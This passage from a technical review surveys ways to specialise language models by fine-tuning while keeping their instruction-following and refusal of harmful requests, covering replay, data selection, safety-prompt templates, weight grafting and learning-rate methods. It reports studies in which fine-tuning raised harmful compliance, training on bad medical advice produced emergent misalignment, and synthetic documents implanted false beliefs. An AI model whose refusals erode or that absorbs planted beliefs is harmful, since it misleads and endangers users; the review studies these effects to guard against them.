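$L_0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the amount of domain text, $N$ is the number of weights, and $p$ is the share of pretraining text in the mix. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each domain. Forgetting increases with the amount of domain text and decreases with model size. Adding pretraining text has the same effect in the formula as using a larger model.

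For court opinions, $B$ is 263 and $\alpha$ is 0.78. With 1% pretraining text, $1+Bp$ is 3.63, so the model forgets as if it were 3.6 times larger. The middle term falls to $3.63^{-0.78}$, or 37% of its value without replay. It falls to 24% for abstracts of medical papers, and to about 4% for a set of mathematics problems that differs greatly from the pretraining text. Going by the formula, 1% pretraining text prevents a little under two-thirds of the forgetting that depends on the domain text in law, although Bethune and colleagues say that it "prevents" forgetting.

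That is still a large benefit for very little data. In one typical run, the model saw only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text before it reached its best score on the domain. The loss on domain text barely changed, and when domain text was scarce, adding a little pretraining text could lower it. But a small sample may not be enough for a long run, because the model starts to memorise passages it sees many times.

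The result may not apply to instruction-following or refusal. All the models were base models, and ordinary web text contains few examples of either behaviour. Thinking Machines needed about 30% chat data to keep most of Qwen3-8B's IFEval score, far more than 1%. A team that specialises an instruct model probably needs to replay conversations and refusals, even if it also includes some general text.

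### Choosing domain examples on a drift budget

Replay adds data to offset the damage, while the method in *SAFE-DRIFT* selects the domain examples that should cause the least damage. This selection requires a large pool of candidate training examples, a small target set that represents the desired skill, and a reference set of prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

The method first works out the ideal change to the weights, $\Delta\theta$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the target set, so that moving against $g$ improves the skill. Let $F$ be the Fisher matrix for the reference prompts, which shows how strongly each direction of change in the weights affects the model's answers to them. The problem is to

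$$\text{maximise } -g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta \le \rho \ \text{ and } \ \lVert\Delta\theta\rVert \le \epsilon$$

The first limit, $\rho$, is the drift budget. It caps the approximate KL divergence between the old and new models on the reference prompts. The second limit, $\epsilon$, keeps the step small enough for the approximation to hold. When both limits matter, the best step is proportional to

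$$-(F+\alpha I)^{-1}g$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is a positive number that depends on the budget. Suppose the skill would improve equally from a change in either of two directions, but one of them costs 25 units of drift and the other costs 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the step moves in proportion to $1/26$ along the costly direction and $1/2$ along the cheap one, or 13 times as far along the cheap one. The method then picks the training examples whose combined gradients come closest to that step.

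The medical experiment used OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and a pool of about 2,000 exam questions, from which each method selected a quarter. The reference prompts came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. DSIR and LESS are existing methods that choose the examples most similar to the target set. The table shows changes in points on a 100-point scale, averaged over three runs.

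| Selection method | MedQA | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA points lost per MedQA point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +3.3 | −6.9 | 2.1 |
| DSIR | +3.9 | −8.3 | 2.1 |
| LESS | +2.1 | −6.2 | 3.0 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +1.5 | −3.8 | 2.5 |

The model trained with SAFE-DRIFT lost the least truthfulness, but it also learned the least medicine. Random selection lost fewer TruthfulQA points per MedQA point gained, so training on fewer random examples might have worked as well. According to SAFE-DRIFT's diagnostics, about 77% of the candidate examples would have improved the medical skill partly through directions that also affected the reference prompts. This left few ways to learn medicine without drift, which helps explain the method's worse ratio.

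The results for code were better. SAFE-DRIFT improved the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, by 13.2 points, almost as much as random selection (13.6). A measure of stereotyping changed by 0.15 points, compared with 0.54 under random selection, but that difference is smaller than the variation between runs. SAFE-DRIFT also produced a larger gain and less drift than baselines that replayed reference examples as 10% or 20% of their data.

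None of these experiments tried to protect refusal. In principle, a team could do so by putting harmful requests in the reference set. It wouldn't have to write refusals, because the method compares the new model's answers with the old model's. But if domain training has to change the directions that control refusal, as medical training apparently did for truthfulness, the team would have to accept a smaller domain gain.

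### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

The text around each training example also affects how often the model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning. A prompt template is the fixed text that a chat product wraps around each user's request. It may include a safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful but avoid harmful answers. Developers usually use the same template in training and deployment to get the best performance. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that using the same template for both can make a model refuse far fewer harmful requests.

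They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with and without a safety prompt, then tested each version both ways. The last column is the share of 400 harmful requests that the model answered.

| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in deployment | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| Original model | Yes | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| No | No | 33.4% | 11.0% |
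| Yes | Yes | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| No | Yes | 30.0% | 1.1% |

The best combination was to train without the safety prompt and deploy with it. Compared with using the prompt in both training and deployment, this cut harmful compliance from 18.1% to 1.1% and lowered mathematics accuracy by 3.5 points. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same change cut harmful compliance from 27.0% to 4.5% and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

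Lyu and colleagues say they don't fully understand why this works. One plausible reason is that when a safety prompt precedes thousands of ordinary answers, the model learns to answer whenever that prompt appears. If the prompt is left out of fine-tuning, its earlier association with refusal may survive.

The benefit was smaller in medicine, mainly because the model answered few harmful requests even when the safety prompt was used in both training and deployment. After training on ChatDoctor, a set of conversations between patients and doctors, Llama 2 answered 3.8% of the harmful requests in that case and 1.5% when the prompt was used only in deployment. Its medical answers scored equally well in both cases.

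Templates may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. After the same training on GSM8K, Llama 2 answered 11% of the harmful requests with a plain chat template and 46% with the template Qi and colleagues used in their original experiments on Alpaca. Neither template included a safety prompt.

Lyu and colleagues also compared the safety prompt with added refusals. They mixed about 2,500 of the safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues into the mathematics data, using the plain template in training and deployment. Harmful compliance on the 400 direct requests fell from 11% to 0.3%. On 100 harmful requests embedded in mathematics problems, which did not resemble the safety examples, it fell only from 22% to 14%. Adding the safety prompt in deployment without the safety examples reduced that rate to 5%, and using both reduced it to 4%.

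A safety prompt works only where the organisation controls the model's input. If a hospital publishes its model's weights, anyone who downloads them can omit the prompt, but the refusals the model learned from training examples remain.

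## Should specialisation start from the base model or the instruct model?

Most of the experiments described so far started from an instruct model. A team can also train the base model, which has little instruction-following or refusal to lose, and add both behaviours afterwards. When the training data are raw text, this usually produces a model that follows instructions better. The effect on refusal is less certain, because few studies comparing the two starting points have tested it.

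There are two ways to supply the missing behaviours. One is to repeat the alignment training (the instruction and safety training that turned the original base model into an instruct model). The other, called grafting, is to subtract the published base model's weights from the published instruct model's weights and add the difference to the specialised base model's.

### Repeating the alignment training

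A team rarely has the original developer's alignment data, so it has to use a substitute. How well the model refuses then depends on what it learns from the substitute.

Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct is a cybersecurity model built on the base version of Llama 3.1. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning, yet the model rejected or safely answered 92% of 400 harmful requests. A later report on its reasoning version, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), puts the figure for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct at 95%, against 62.75% for Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of Cisco's model, which used its default system prompt, while the report mentions none for Meta's.

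Repeated training may also leave general abilities below those of the original instruct model. *Soro* (2026) describes Tajik chatbots built from Google's Gemma 3 by continued pretraining and then instruction tuning. The best final version was a weighted average of Soro (80%) and Gemma 3's instruct model (20%), and it recovered some general ability.

### The arithmetic of grafting

Grafting requires no further training once the base model has learned the domain. If $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights, the calculation is

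$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{domain}} + s\,(\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

where $\theta_{\text{domain}}$ is the specialised base model and $s$ is a scale factor, usually 1. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.53 in the instruct model, and domain training lowers the base model's value to 0.46. The difference is 0.03, so the new weight is 0.49. With $s = 0.5$ it would be 0.475.

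At $s = 1$, the two changes can be added in either order. Domain training moved the weight by −0.04, and adding that to the instruct model's 0.53 also gives 0.49. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) use this identity to describe grafting as domain training followed by the alignment training the developer has already done.

The scale factor needs testing. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) treats it as an important design choice, because a larger share of the difference restores more instruction-following but can undo some of what the base model has just learned.

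Grafting can fail if domain training has moved the model too far, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. Suppose some behaviour depends on the product of two weights, which are 2 and 1 in the base model. Alignment training raises the second weight by 0.5, so the product rises by 1. If domain training has changed the first weight from 2 to 1.9, adding the same 0.5 still raises the product by 0.95. If domain training has instead changed the first weight to −1, adding 0.5 lowers the product by 0.5, the opposite of the intended effect.

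*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) moved fine-tuning updates between checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. Transfer worked best between checkpoints that were close together and linearly connected, meaning that models on the straight line between their weights also perform well. No study establishes how far apart the checkpoints can safely be, so a team has to test the resulting model.

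### Grafting after training on raw text

The best evidence on refusal comes from *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early study of language adaptation that trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. *Chat Vector* compared grafting with instruction tuning on about 80,000 Chinese examples, and also tested starting from Meta's chat model. GPT-4 scored answers to 80 general questions from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5 judged the safety of replies to 200 prompts in each of seven categories, such as insults and crime, and the last column averages the rates for the seven categories.

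| Starting model | After training on Chinese text | Answer quality | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Instruction tuning | 6.13 | 21.4% |
| Base | Graft | 7.03 | 6.1% |
| Base | Instruction tuning, then graft | 7.37 | 3.4% |
| Chat | Instruction tuning | 6.46 | 7.9% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because both models had the same training data. Starting from the base model and grafting at the end produced about 47 unsafe replies in 1,400, compared with 110 for the other model. The first row shows the danger of repeating only part of the alignment training. That model could follow instructions, but 66% of its replies in the insult category were unsafe.

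These are rates of unsafe output, and the study did not test for over-refusal. Grafting also restored some of the chat model's tendency to reply in English. The grafted model without instruction tuning answered only 62.6% of the safety prompts in Chinese, and a similar model built on an existing Chinese Llama answered only 20.9% in Chinese. Halving the graft's strength fixed the language problem in the second model, but its unsafe replies rose from 0.7% to 16.2% and its answer quality score fell from 7.07 to 4.61. For an existing instruction-tuned version of that model, a half-strength graft was enough to keep the replies safe and in Chinese.

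In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) measured instruction-following but not refusal. They trained both the instruct and base versions of Llama 3 8B on up to a billion tokens of recent news, then added the weight difference between the original instruct and base models to the trained base model. The table shows the share of individual IFEval instructions each model followed, under the test's more lenient scoring.

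| News tokens | Instruct model trained directly | Base model trained, then grafted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | – |
| 100 million | 45.7% | 57.7% |
| 500 million | 45.3% | 56.5% |
| 1 billion | 41.0% | 57.8% |

Training the instruct model directly lowered its score by 12 points, while the grafted models scored higher than the original instruct model. That improvement is suspicious, because news articles are unlikely to have taught the models to count words or avoid commas. A later study of chip-design models measured 82.6% for the same unmodified instruct model on the same measure, so Jindal and colleagues' setup probably didn't bring out the model's full ability, perhaps because it left out the chat format. The gap between the two starting points is more believable than the grafted models' apparent gain over the original.

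Grafting did less well in another of their tests, where it preserved mathematical ability better than direct training but adherence to the answer format worse. After a billion tokens, the grafted model solved 73% of GSM8K's mathematics problems, compared with 68% for the directly trained model. When answers also had to be in the expected format, the grafted model scored 50% and the directly trained model 55%. The original instruct model scored 75% on both measures. The benchmarks contained no questions about the news articles, so they can't show which model had learned more from the articles.

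Jindal and colleagues also transferred weight differences from one model version to another. Adding Llama 3.1's difference to the Llama 3 base model gave an IFEval score of 57.2%, above the 53.4% of Llama 3's own instruct model. The method worked poorly for Qwen models with 1.5 billion weights. Adding Qwen2's difference to the Qwen2.5 base model lowered its score from 28.2% to 26.5%, below the 39.1% of Qwen2.5's instruct model. The team attributes the weaker results to model size, but the two Qwen versions may also have been too different.

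### Averaging with an instruct model

A team can also mix a finished specialised model with an instruct model. Deng, Bai and Ren (2024), in *ChipAlign*, did this for ChipNeMo, which Nvidia had made from the Llama 2 70B base model with 24 billion tokens of chip-design text and code and about 57,000 instruction examples. Their method follows a curved path between the two sets of weights, but when the sets are very similar this is almost a weighted average:

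$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx 0.6\,\theta_{\text{chip}} + 0.4\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}$$

For the weight in the earlier example, averaging gives $0.6\times0.46 + 0.4\times0.53 = 0.488$. This keeps 60% of the domain change and 40% of the alignment change, while a graft at full strength keeps all of both.

ChipNeMo fully followed the instructions in 27.9% of IFEval prompts, compared with 43.2% for Llama 2's chat model and 54.3% for a merge of the two. Deng and colleagues think the merged model beat both because ChipNeMo's own instruction training complemented Meta's. The merged model also scored 74 out of 100 on 39 questions from Nvidia's engineers, compared with 67 for ChipNeMo, and did about as well as ChipNeMo on multiple-choice tests of chip knowledge. Deng and colleagues did not test refusal.

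They also fine-tuned the instruct version of Llama 3 8B on about 2,000 questions about chip-design software. Its IFEval score fell from 67.5% to 60.0%, but averaging the tuned model with the original raised it to 69.9%. Here the average amounts to keeping about 60% of the fine-tuning. Averaging also raised the score on the software questions from 0.342 to 0.383, possibly because 20 passes through so little data had been too many. Researchers still use this method. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a clinical study, continued pretraining from an instruct model and then merged the result with the original to preserve instruction-following.

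### Grafting after training on questions and answers

Many organisations have question-and-answer pairs instead of a large body of text. A base model can learn from these too. In *Shadow-FT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed training the base model on them and adding the resulting update to the instruct model. They argue that this works because the two models' weights are so similar. For Llama 3.1 8B, the sum of the absolute differences was only 1.6% of the combined size of the weights. This supports their argument less than it seems to, because those small differences are also what make the instruct model follow instructions.

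Direct LoRA and full fine-tuning on 2,000 general instruction examples lowered Qwen3-4B's average score on 19 tests of mathematics, code and knowledge from 68.0 to 65.7, while the grafted versions averaged 69.4. Grafting's advantage was only 0.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and for Qwen2.5 32B. Direct LoRA training on a coding dataset lowered Qwen3-8B's coding average from 72.7 to 67.4, while grafting raised it to 73.5. The results favour grafting, at least for Qwen3, but the 19 tests include neither IFEval nor any measure of refusal.

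Grafting may preserve old behaviour partly because the grafted update has less effect. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the kind of bad medical advice that causes emergent misalignment. After direct training, 15% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Grafting with the same data produced 0.13% at normal strength, and the rate reached 15.8% only when they tripled the update. Grafted updates were also weaker with other chat-format data, but not with documents. A grafted model that keeps its old behaviour may therefore also have learned less of the new task, so teams should compare domain scores before concluding that grafting improves retention. *GIFT* (2026) tries to make the update fit better by using the instruct model's confidence in each token to weight the base model's training loss.

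### A comparison of all three

Nutter and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison so far, although they were changing models' beliefs rather than teaching them a profession. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents that presented false claims as true. They scored how far each model accepted the claims, and averaged its results on science, general knowledge, IFEval and tool use.

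| Model | Acceptance of the claims | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 9.8 | 78.9 |
| Trained directly | 92.8 | 63.6 |
| Trained directly, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 |

At roughly the same level of learning, direct training reduced ability by 12.6 points and grafting by 0.8 (third row), so the graft's advantage was not merely a result of learning less. The advantage was smaller in the team's experiments on hidden behaviours, where Llama 3.3 70B lost about six points with either method. After a second training stage in those experiments, the grafted Qwen model scored 9.5 points lower on IFEval than the directly trained one.

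To test repeated alignment, the team trained the Qwen3-14B base model on documents about animal welfare and then on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. This model solved 92% of GSM8K's problems, compared with 65% for a grafted counterpart and 3% for a directly trained one. The three models' averages across a broader set of abilities were within about four points of each other. Repeating the alignment training also had the fewest side effects on the model's other beliefs. Direct training made the model noticeably more willing to accept that invented companies and drugs exist, which could be a problem for a model that advises on companies or drugs.

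The tests included XSTest, which covers both refusal and over-refusal, but the average across abilities excludes it. The evidence that grafting has an advantage for refusal still comes mainly from the Chinese experiments of 2023.

### Longer pretraining can make a base model more fragile

The base model with the most pretraining is not always the best one to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of response quality, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had been the better base model before tuning.

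The proposed cause is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. The team trained models of 15 to 90 million weights on different amounts of text, then added random noise of a fixed size. The longer the pretraining, the more the noise damaged the model's predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage after longer pretraining. Past a certain point, the extra damage outweighs the gain from the extra pretraining. A follow-up, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), attributes the growing sensitivity to how developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a pretraining method that favours less sensitive weights delayed the effect in a 60-million-weight model.

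Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in 7-billion-weight OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models saw at most about 430 tokens per weight, whereas the effect appeared in OLMo-1B at around 2,500. Llama 3 8B was pretrained on about 1,900. If the ratio is what matters, which nobody has established, small models with very long pretraining are most at risk. None of this work measured refusal, and it compares base models only with one another, so it gives no reason to prefer an instruct model built on the same pretraining.

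### What each route requires

| Route | Domain data | Published weights | Alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the instruct model directly | Question-and-answer pairs; raw text is riskier | Instruct only | None, unless the team repairs the model |
| Train the base model and repeat alignment | Raw text, with or without pairs | Base only | Instruction and safety data, and the means to train on them |
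| Train the base model and graft | Raw text; pairs may need a stronger update | Base and instruct | None |

Grafting also needs weight matrices of the same shape. If a team adds tokens to the model's vocabulary, the matrices that handle individual tokens no longer match. Huang and colleagues had this problem with a Chinese version of Mistral, so they left those matrices out and grafted the rest at half strength.

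A team can keep using a grafted update after replacing the instruct model it was first made for. Nutter and colleagues trained one update on OLMo 3 before its instruction tuning, and it worked on the checkpoints from every later stage. Updates trained after instruction tuning had begun damaged the model's other beliefs and preferences more, so specialisation should start from a true base model.

Some teams combine the routes. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026), which uses Portuguese oil-drilling reports, includes a design that trains a LoRA adapter on raw text with the base model, applies it to the instruct model, and then fine-tunes the instruct model on questions and answers. The last step trains the instruct model directly, so it can still weaken the behaviour that training the adapter on the base model was meant to protect.

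## How much depends on the learning rate, training length and LoRA?

A team that trains an instruct model directly still has to choose the size of each weight update, the number of examples per update and the length of training. Researchers disagree about how much these choices can help preserve safety. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that fine-tuning for capability "inevitably compromises safety" and derives theoretical limits on the trade-off. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the damage to poor training settings.

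Both could be right, because ordinary runs may fall well short of the limit on the best possible run. In several experiments, a lower learning rate preserved far more of the model's earlier behaviour with almost no loss in task performance. It worked less well when the model had a lot to learn.

### Refusal with gentler training

Kim and colleagues varied the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples in each update) and gradient accumulation, which mimics a larger batch by combining several into one update. They trained for more epochs at the slower settings to compensate. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 520 harmful requests. MT-Bench scores conversation quality from 1 to 10.

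| Training | Dolly: harmful compliance | Dolly: MT-Bench | Alpaca: harmful compliance | Alpaca: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 16.0% | 4.46 | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Replay of safety examples | 4.8% | 4.30 | 9.8% | 4.97 |
| Best settings found | 4.6% | 4.89 | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 | 3.1% | 5.38 |

Better training settings protected refusal about as well as adding safety data did. Lower learning rates and larger effective batches both helped. One reason may be that refusal is more sensitive to weight changes than other behaviour is. Adding random noise to the model's weights eliminated refusals at a noise level where the MT-Bench score was still falling slowly.

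The improvement was much smaller for disguised harmful requests, where the best settings lowered compliance from 57.5% to 48.9%. The score on harmless prompts from the same collection also fell, from 80.5 to 74.8, so part of the apparent safety gain may be over-refusal. MT-Bench tests general conversation, which the original model could already handle, so a run that learned almost nothing from Dolly could still score well. These results therefore don't show that the safety gain would remain when comparing runs with equal domain accuracy.

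The weight-averaging method keeps a running average of the model's weights during training:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Kim and colleagues attribute its success to the original weights that remain in the average. This seems inconsistent with the formula, because at $\eta = 0.25$, the value they found best, the original weights' share falls below one part in a million after ten updates. The results may be sound, but either they have another explanation or the code differs from the formula.

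Longer training reduced harmful compliance from 15.6% to 8.6% at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, but at $5\times10^{-5}$ it stayed high through later epochs. This could be one reason why Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw refusal recover with more training and Fraser and colleagues did not. But the data can matter more than any of these settings. With the default settings, training on 50,000 examples from ORCA, another general instruction set, left harmful compliance at 0.2%.

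### One more correct answer, thirty points of IFEval

*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin et al., 2025) makes a similar case for general abilities. It reports that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the loss of general ability, but doesn't always eliminate it, while keeping comparable domain performance. When that isn't enough, the paper recommends token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which makes the model learn less from low-probability tokens. TALR multiplies each token's loss by $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the training token and $\tau$ is a constant. With $\tau = 1$, a token with probability 0.9 keeps 90% of its weight and one with probability 0.01 keeps 1%.

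The clearest comparison at equal accuracy is in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* by Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to call software tools. A learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ with batches of 64 raised its tool-use score from 41.2% to 67.4%, but IFEval fell from 73.3 to 40.1. A rate of $1\times10^{-5}$ with batches of 16 reached 66.3% and kept IFEval at 69.9. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so the first setting produced one more correct answer, on average, than the second, with an IFEval score 30 points lower.

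Sometimes the higher learning rate gave worse results on both the trained task and other abilities. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on MMLU-style questions, the lower rate raised its task score by 12.1 points with no loss elsewhere, while the higher rate raised it by 9.3 points and lowered scores on other abilities by 33 points on average.

They then tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each of three tasks and chose the combination with the highest sum of task score and average retention. Higher is better in every column of the table. WildGuardTest measures refusal of harmful requests, and WildJailbreak measures refusal mainly of disguised harmful requests.

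| Qwen2.5-7B trained on | Task score | IFEval | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | – | 73.3 | 77.2 | 21.5 |
| Chemistry | 33.9 → 68.6 | 64.2 | 75.1 | 18.0 |
| Tool use | 41.2 → 69.8 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 17.6 |
| US bar exam | 49.7 → 73.0 | 50.4 | 65.2 | 10.7 |

The chemistry model's IFEval score fell by nine points, but its average loss across nine abilities was only 1.4 points, partly because scores barely changed on the four multiple-choice tests and coding improved. Joshi and colleagues describe the forgetting in the first two tasks as mild, but such an average can hide a loss that a company's users would notice.

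Bar-exam training involved a trade-off, since limiting the average loss to three points reduced the best gain on the exam from 23.3 points to 7.3. In a larger model with 14 billion weights, bar-exam training lowered the IFEval score by only two points, compared with 23 for the smaller model, but the WildJailbreak score fell from 32.8 to 15.2.

The advice on batch size conflicts. Kim and colleagues favour large batches, while Joshi and colleagues found that at low learning rates, models trained with batches of 16 learned at least as much as those trained with larger batches, and forgot no more. Smaller batches mean more updates over a fixed number of epochs, and the extra updates may be harmless only when each one is small.

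### Smaller steps when the loss is high

A fixed low learning rate slows the whole run. Prashant and colleagues, whose fine-tuned Qwen3-4B wrote replies a third of their former length, proposed slowing only the updates most likely to do damage. They derive that, for small steps, the rise in loss on old tasks from one update is at most proportional to

$$\eta_i\sqrt{L_i}$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate and $L_i$ is the loss on the current batch. The argument has two steps. A small update can change the model's old predictions only in proportion to the learning rate times the size of the gradient. The gradient, in turn, can't exceed a constant times the square root of the loss. Their method, called FINCH, keeps the product steady by setting

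$$\eta_i = \min\!\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L_i+\varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right)$$

Here $\bar L_i$ is a running average of the loss, $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero, and $\eta_{\max}$, the cap on the learning rate, is $5\times10^{-5}$. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate rises fourfold, unless it reaches the cap first. Standard schedules instead raise the rate during a brief warmup and then lower it until training ends.

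Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH on facts about invented authors, chemistry questions and instructions in Galician. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The Galician score is how often a judge rated the tuned model's language at least as good as the original's, with ties adjusted so that the original scores 50.

| Method | Authors: accuracy | IFEval change | Chemistry: accuracy | IFEval change | Galician: score | IFEval change |
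|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.5 | – | 29.2 | – | 50.0 | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 | −9.4 | 62.5 | −17.6 | 89.0 | −25.1 |
| SFT, low learning rate | 65.8 | +3.1 | 56.7 | +4.9 | 77.5 | −0.1 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −4.5 | 48.3 | −2.5 | 77.5 | −3.5 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −9.1 | 51.7 | −2.1 | 90.5 | −45.6 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.5 | 65.0 | −4.4 | 90.0 | 0.0 |

With a fixed low learning rate, the model kept its instruction-following but learned only 41% as much about the authors as it did with ordinary SFT. Some loss of accuracy was likely because the team had chosen the highest rate that kept average forgetting under two points, but the contrast with tool use is still large. A model may need bigger changes to learn new facts than to apply what it already knows. TALR has a similar difficulty because it gives less weight to tokens like the names and dates in a new biography.

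FINCH matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT on all three tasks and kept most or all of the IFEval score, so its advantage remains at equal accuracy. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern. After training on the author questions, it lost 21.7 IFEval points with ordinary SFT (83.3% accuracy) and none with FINCH (84.3% accuracy).

It is less certain how much of this comes from adapting to the loss. The team chose each ordinary SFT run for its accuracy alone, and Joshi and colleagues found that this can select needlessly destructive settings. Ordinary SFT could also use a rate of $1\times10^{-4}$, twice FINCH's maximum. A fairer comparison would include a constant rate between those of the two SFT rows. Some of the tests also look small. The chemistry scores differ by multiples of 0.83 points, which implies about 120 questions. Llama's IFEval changes after Galician training are all close to multiples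 of 4.2 points, which would fit a test of only two dozen items. None of the tests measured refusal.

### Less weight on confident disagreements

In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace forgetting to particular tokens rather than whole batches. For example, a training answer might contain "truncated icosahedron" where the model gave "ball" a very high probability. Training against such a confident prediction produces a large gradient, which they argue overwrites other things the model has learned.

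TALR would discount this token because its probability is low. But a token can also have a low probability because the model is unsure what comes next, and those are often the tokens worth learning. Entropy separates the two cases, since it measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens $v$:

$$H_t = -\sum_v P_t(v)\ln P_t(v)$$

The method multiplies each token's loss by its entropy, calculated over the 20 most probable tokens and divided by the maximum possible value:

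$$L = -\sum_t \frac{H_t}{\ln 20}\,\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose the model gives "ball" a probability of 0.99 and the training token 0.01. The entropy is 0.056, so the weight is about 0.02, and the token's loss shrinks from 4.61 to 0.09. If the model instead divides its probability equally among four tokens, including the training token, the weight is 0.46 and the loss goes from 1.39 to 0.64. The uncertain token now contributes about seven times as much loss as the confident one, although its unweighted loss was less than a third as large. Tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly also get little weight, but their loss was already close to zero.

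| Model and domain | Task: before | Task: SFT | Task: entropy-adaptive | IFEval: before | IFEval: SFT | IFEval: entropy-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 85.0 | 75.3 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tool use | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 81.0 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 78.3 | 74.2 | 78.4 |

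The last row is the best evidence for the method, because the model achieved almost the full gain in mathematics without losing any instruction-following. The medical result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ordinary SFT lost ten points on IFEval and gained only one point of medical accuracy. This suggests a badly chosen run more than an effect of learning medicine. In tool use, the entropy-adaptive model lost less than ordinary SFT but also gained only a third as much.

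Diao and colleagues used one learning rate, $1\times10^{-5}$, for every method and trained for ten epochs, so a lower rate or a shorter run might have closed the gap. They also picked each checkpoint by its average score on the same benchmarks they reported, which tends to inflate every method's scores.

They did not test refusal either, but the rule could plausibly affect it. If a medical dataset answers a question that the model would confidently refuse, the model confidently predicts a different first word from the one in the dataset, and the method would largely ignore that word. This could preserve refusals, but it could also stop a hospital from teaching the model to answer legitimate questions about lethal doses. The team warns that the method suits cases where the model's confident beliefs are worth keeping, not cases where the purpose is to change them.

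### How many numbers LoRA trains

For a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA at rank $r$ trains $r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices in each, and at rank 16 the count for one layer is:

| Matrices in one layer | Size of each | Original weights in each | LoRA weights in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attention matrices (query, output) | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 131,072 |
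| 2 attention matrices (key, value) | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 81,920 |
| 3 feed-forward matrices | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 million | 294,912 |

That makes 1,310,720 trained parameters per layer and about 41.9 million in the whole model, equal to 0.5% of its 8 billion weights. About two-thirds of them belong to the feed-forward matrices. A team that applies LoRA only to attention, as many early users did, trains 13.6 million.

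### Does LoRA forget less, or only learn less?

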